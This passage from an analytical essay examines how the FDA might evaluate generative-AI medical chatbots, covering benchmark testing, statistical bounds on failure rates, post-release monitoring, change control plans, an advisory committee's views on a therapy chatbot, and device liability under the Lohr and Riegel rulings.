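Innolitics lists ten things the benchmarks could measure, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, admitting uncertainty and calculating doses. Several of these measurements would detect problems that approved wording can't prevent. Testers would rephrase questions, which could show whether "my blood thinner" gets the same answer as "warfarin". They would also run long conversations, which could include the follow-up "What about just one?" Refusing too often would count as a failure too.

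The people who grade the answers should be independent of both the company and the model's developer. FDA would apply the same principle to a language model used as a grader. It also recognizes that public benchmarks can be misleading, since the questions may have been in a model's training data.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms, in rising order of rigor:

1. The company runs the product on past inputs from real patients.
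2. The product runs alongside ordinary care, but nobody acts on its output. This is called shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the product's answers in real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients who use the product, sometimes in a randomized trial.

FDA might not require the fifth form for every product. When a question has no single correct answer, the agency might compare the product with a panel of clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. The median clinician could be a low standard for some dangers, given how many pharmacists in the West Bank survey got the question about ibuprofen wrong.

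Lenz makes the more basic point that FDA doesn't discuss how a company should set the pass mark for a product whose answers vary. The Chamber objects to the word "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks instead. The objection is reasonable because a chatbot that handles drug interactions well may still be bad at recognizing a heart attack.

### Monitoring and master files

After release, a company could repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance. FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested this trade for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it.

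Many companies will build on a foundation model that they know little about. To address this, FDA has proposed a voluntary master file in which the model's developer would confidentially describe its structure, training data, known failures in health care and plans for notifying customers of updates. A device company could then refer to the file with the developer's permission, without seeing the confidential details.

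According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a master file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. Device companies could create an incentive by choosing only models that have a master file, but that works only if several good models have one.

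RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice. Monitoring is likely to be one point of dispute, since it has met resistance before. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" monitoring requirements for AI devices could undermine safety and innovation, according to Healthcare Dive. AdvaMed prefers existing quality rules, applied according to risk. But FDA can hardly rely on monitoring to make up for weaker evidence before release if companies decide how much monitoring to do.

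### What advisers said about a hypothetical therapy chatbot

On November 6, 2025, FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a language model, that would treat major depression in adults who weren't in therapy. FDA asked the committee how its views would change as the company offered the chatbot to more people with less supervision. The *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the answers.

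| Version of the chatbot | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| By prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, but needs strong trials and monitoring |
| Without a prescription, for people already diagnosed | Conceivable only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Without a prescription, diagnosing and treating depression itself | Much riskier, because AI couldn't yet reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicide risk |
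| The same, for several conditions | The riskiest version for adults |
| For people aged 21 or younger | Needs large pediatric trials, and members were very uncomfortable with unsupervised use |

The same model could write the same sentences in all five versions, but the risk depends on who reads them and whether a clinician has examined that person first. A reviewer who approved only the text would miss these differences in risk.

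Members also wanted trials to compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list, since people on a waiting list receive no treatment. They asked for measures of how well patients function in daily life and how often the chatbot misses an emergency. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that a clinician should examine patients before prescribing the chatbot, and that an app could include a single button to reach help.

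Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the meeting about Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot. Experts wrote its training conversations by hand after earlier versions, trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. In a randomized trial, users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved substantially. But Jacobson's team monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians, and a company would need new evidence to deploy it without them.

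### What a clean test can show

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on $n$ questions and finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. As with Woebot's 2,207 replies, the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

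If the system answers 300 questions without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, it needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim.

A pharmacist who spent five minutes grading each of 30,000 answers would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Software could grade them much faster but would miss some errors. If it missed one dangerous answer in five, the company would need to test about 37,500 answers with none flagged as dangerous, instead of 30,000.

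The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. A company might write 300 scenarios and have software phrase each one in 100 ways, producing 30,000 questions. If the model responds the same way to every phrasing of a scenario, these amount to only 300 independent tests, and the upper bound is 1% rather than 0.01%.

The test questions must also resemble the ones real people ask. Suppose every test question uses the word "warfarin", but 10% of users write "my blood thinner", and the chatbot gives 1% of those users a dangerous answer. The overall rate of dangerous answers is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit the company believes it has proved. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA has noted that retrospective tests and static benchmarks aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing, real conditions.

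An average can also hide a high failure rate in one group of patients. If only 300 of the 30,000 tests involve warfarin, finding no failures shows only that the failure rate for warfarin patients is below about 1%. The company should set a separate target for each serious danger and test enough cases to meet it.

### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version the company tested. A new model may be better on average and still fail on questions that the old one answered well, so the company can't simply combine the old results with the new ones. If a new version comes out every month, the company might need to run another 30,000 tests each time.

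A predetermined change control plan lets a company agree on updates with FDA in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will test them, and assesses their risks. FDA reviews it along with the product. If a change then fits the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without filing a new application. The first plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress expressly authorized them.

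A plan for a drug-interaction chatbot could let the company add newly approved drugs each month if the new version passes a fixed set of tests. It wouldn't let the chatbot start recommending doses, because that would change what the product is for. No sensible plan for a scripted chatbot would have allowed the "systems upgrade" that gave Tessa a generative feature.

Plans work less well when the foundation model's developer makes the change. The device company may not know about the update in advance, or at all. The company can negotiate a contract that requires notice, or pay to keep using one fixed version, but developers eventually retire old models.

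Innolitics has proposed repeating a test every night to detect unannounced changes. Suppose an update raises the rate of dangerous answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the company asks 1,000 fresh questions a night. The first night's test has a 63% chance of finding a failure, and three nights of testing have a 95% chance. Over those three days, a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day would give about 30 dangerous ones. Nightly testing is worthwhile, but whenever it can, the company should test a new version before patients use it.

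### The case for approving systems, and where it is weak

The first argument for system approval is that nobody can read everything a free-writing chatbot might say. MedTech Dive reports that FDA considers the range of possible inputs and outputs potentially too large to test, let alone approve. This is correct for a chatbot that discusses any symptom, but much less convincing for one that only answers questions about common drug interactions, because the company could narrow the product until a pharmacist could approve every answer.

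Supporters can also argue that patients need good advice, and approved sentences don't guarantee it. A response library can give an accurate answer to the wrong question, and several true sentences can create a false impression. Graders who test the whole product can count these failures because they see the patient's question along with the answer. This is the best reason to test the whole system even when experts have approved every sentence. But graders can only mark what they recognize as a failure. For example, Woebot's cheerful reply about a hangover broke none of the four rules its reviewers were checking.

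The comparison with doctors is less persuasive. Society licenses doctors after testing a small sample of what they know, and FDA reasons that it could treat software similarly. But a model that misunderstands one drug interaction can endanger everyone who uses it, while a doctor who makes the same mistake endangers only their own patients. Exams may also predict less about a model's behavior than about a doctor's. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the advisory committee that models had outperformed physicians on licensing exams yet failed to recognize impossible questions and answered them confidently. Current models may do this less often, but a company would have to test for it.

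The case then depends on monitoring to find the rare harms and drift that testing missed. Innolitics argues that a study before release examines one fixed version, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics and its clients would benefit from cheaper applications, but the point is sound. Monitoring also unavoidably carries the risk that some patients will be harmed before anyone detects the problem.

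Several speakers at the 2025 meeting doubted that FDA could supervise such products after release. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research group NCHR, said it was nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially with FDA's limited resources. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted companies to address drift before approval. Jacobson suggested that developers run the tests continuously while FDA audits the process. That is the most practical division of work, but it leaves the company to report its own failures. FINRA's proposal to let brokers decide what needs advance approval would largely do the same.

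Monitoring can also miss serious harm. A company won't normally learn that a patient had a bleed two weeks after a bad answer, and its records would show a polite conversation with a satisfied user. Unless the company can find out what happens to its users, monitoring will mostly measure whether they liked the answers. FDA should therefore accept weaker evidence before release only if the company has already shown that it can track what happens to them.

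### Who answers for an error after approval

FDA's approval of a device can prevent an injured patient from suing its maker, depending on which kind of review the device received. A clause in the 1976 law on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements different from the federal ones. Prescription drugs have no equivalent clause. The Supreme Court has interpreted that clause in two cases involving Medtronic, a device maker.

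In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court allowed Lora Lohr to sue after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The lawsuit could proceed because the pacemaker had reached the market through 510(k) review, which had focused on equivalence to an existing device and had not imposed specific safety requirements on it.

Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the much stricter route for the riskiest devices. FDA reviews the safety and effectiveness of the device itself, and spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such review, compared with 20 hours on a 510(k). The Court ruled eight to one that Riegel couldn't sue under state law for negligent design or labeling, because a verdict for him would in effect have required a different device from the one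 FDA had approved.

Most AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, and so did UpDoc, the insulin app. Their makers therefore generally lack the protection Medtronic had in Riegel. Abrams warned the advisory committee that companies would use FDA's authorization to defend themselves against lawsuits by injured patients. He is largely right about premarket approval, but this defense is much harder under Lohr for a company with only a 510(k) clearance.

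This creates an awkward choice for patient advocates. Zuckerman argued that 510(k) review is inappropriate for therapy chatbots and that FDA should require randomized trials through a stricter route. One such route, premarket approval, would give patients better evidence but make it harder for them to sue. The other is De Novo review, for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. The Supreme Court hasn't decided how much De Novo review protects a company from lawsuits.

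Even after premarket approval, a patient can sue if the company broke FDA's requirements and the same conduct violated a state-law duty. If FDA accepted a chatbot on evidence that dangerous answers were rarer than 1 in 10,000, a patient who received one might have no claim, since the product would have performed as FDA expected. If the company had skipped a required test before an update, the patient would have a much better case. FDA should therefore write specific duties into an approval, such as which tests to run and when to withdraw a version. The Supreme Court has not yet applied these rules to a generative device.

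When patients can't sue the developer, they may sue the doctor or hospital instead. Andrew Trister, chief medical officer of the health technology company Verily, told the committee that those who deploy AI tools usually bear the liability, not those who develop them. In comments on FDA's discussion paper, provider groups asked that developers bear it instead, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

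The maker should be liable for defects that only it could have found. A doctor can't run 30,000 tests before prescribing an app, or detect that a developer replaced the model overnight. A hospital should still be liable for its own decisions, such as offering a chatbot approved for mild depression to someone who is suicidal. To tell these cases apart, a court would need the conversation and the exact version of the software that produced it, so the FDA should require companies to keep both.
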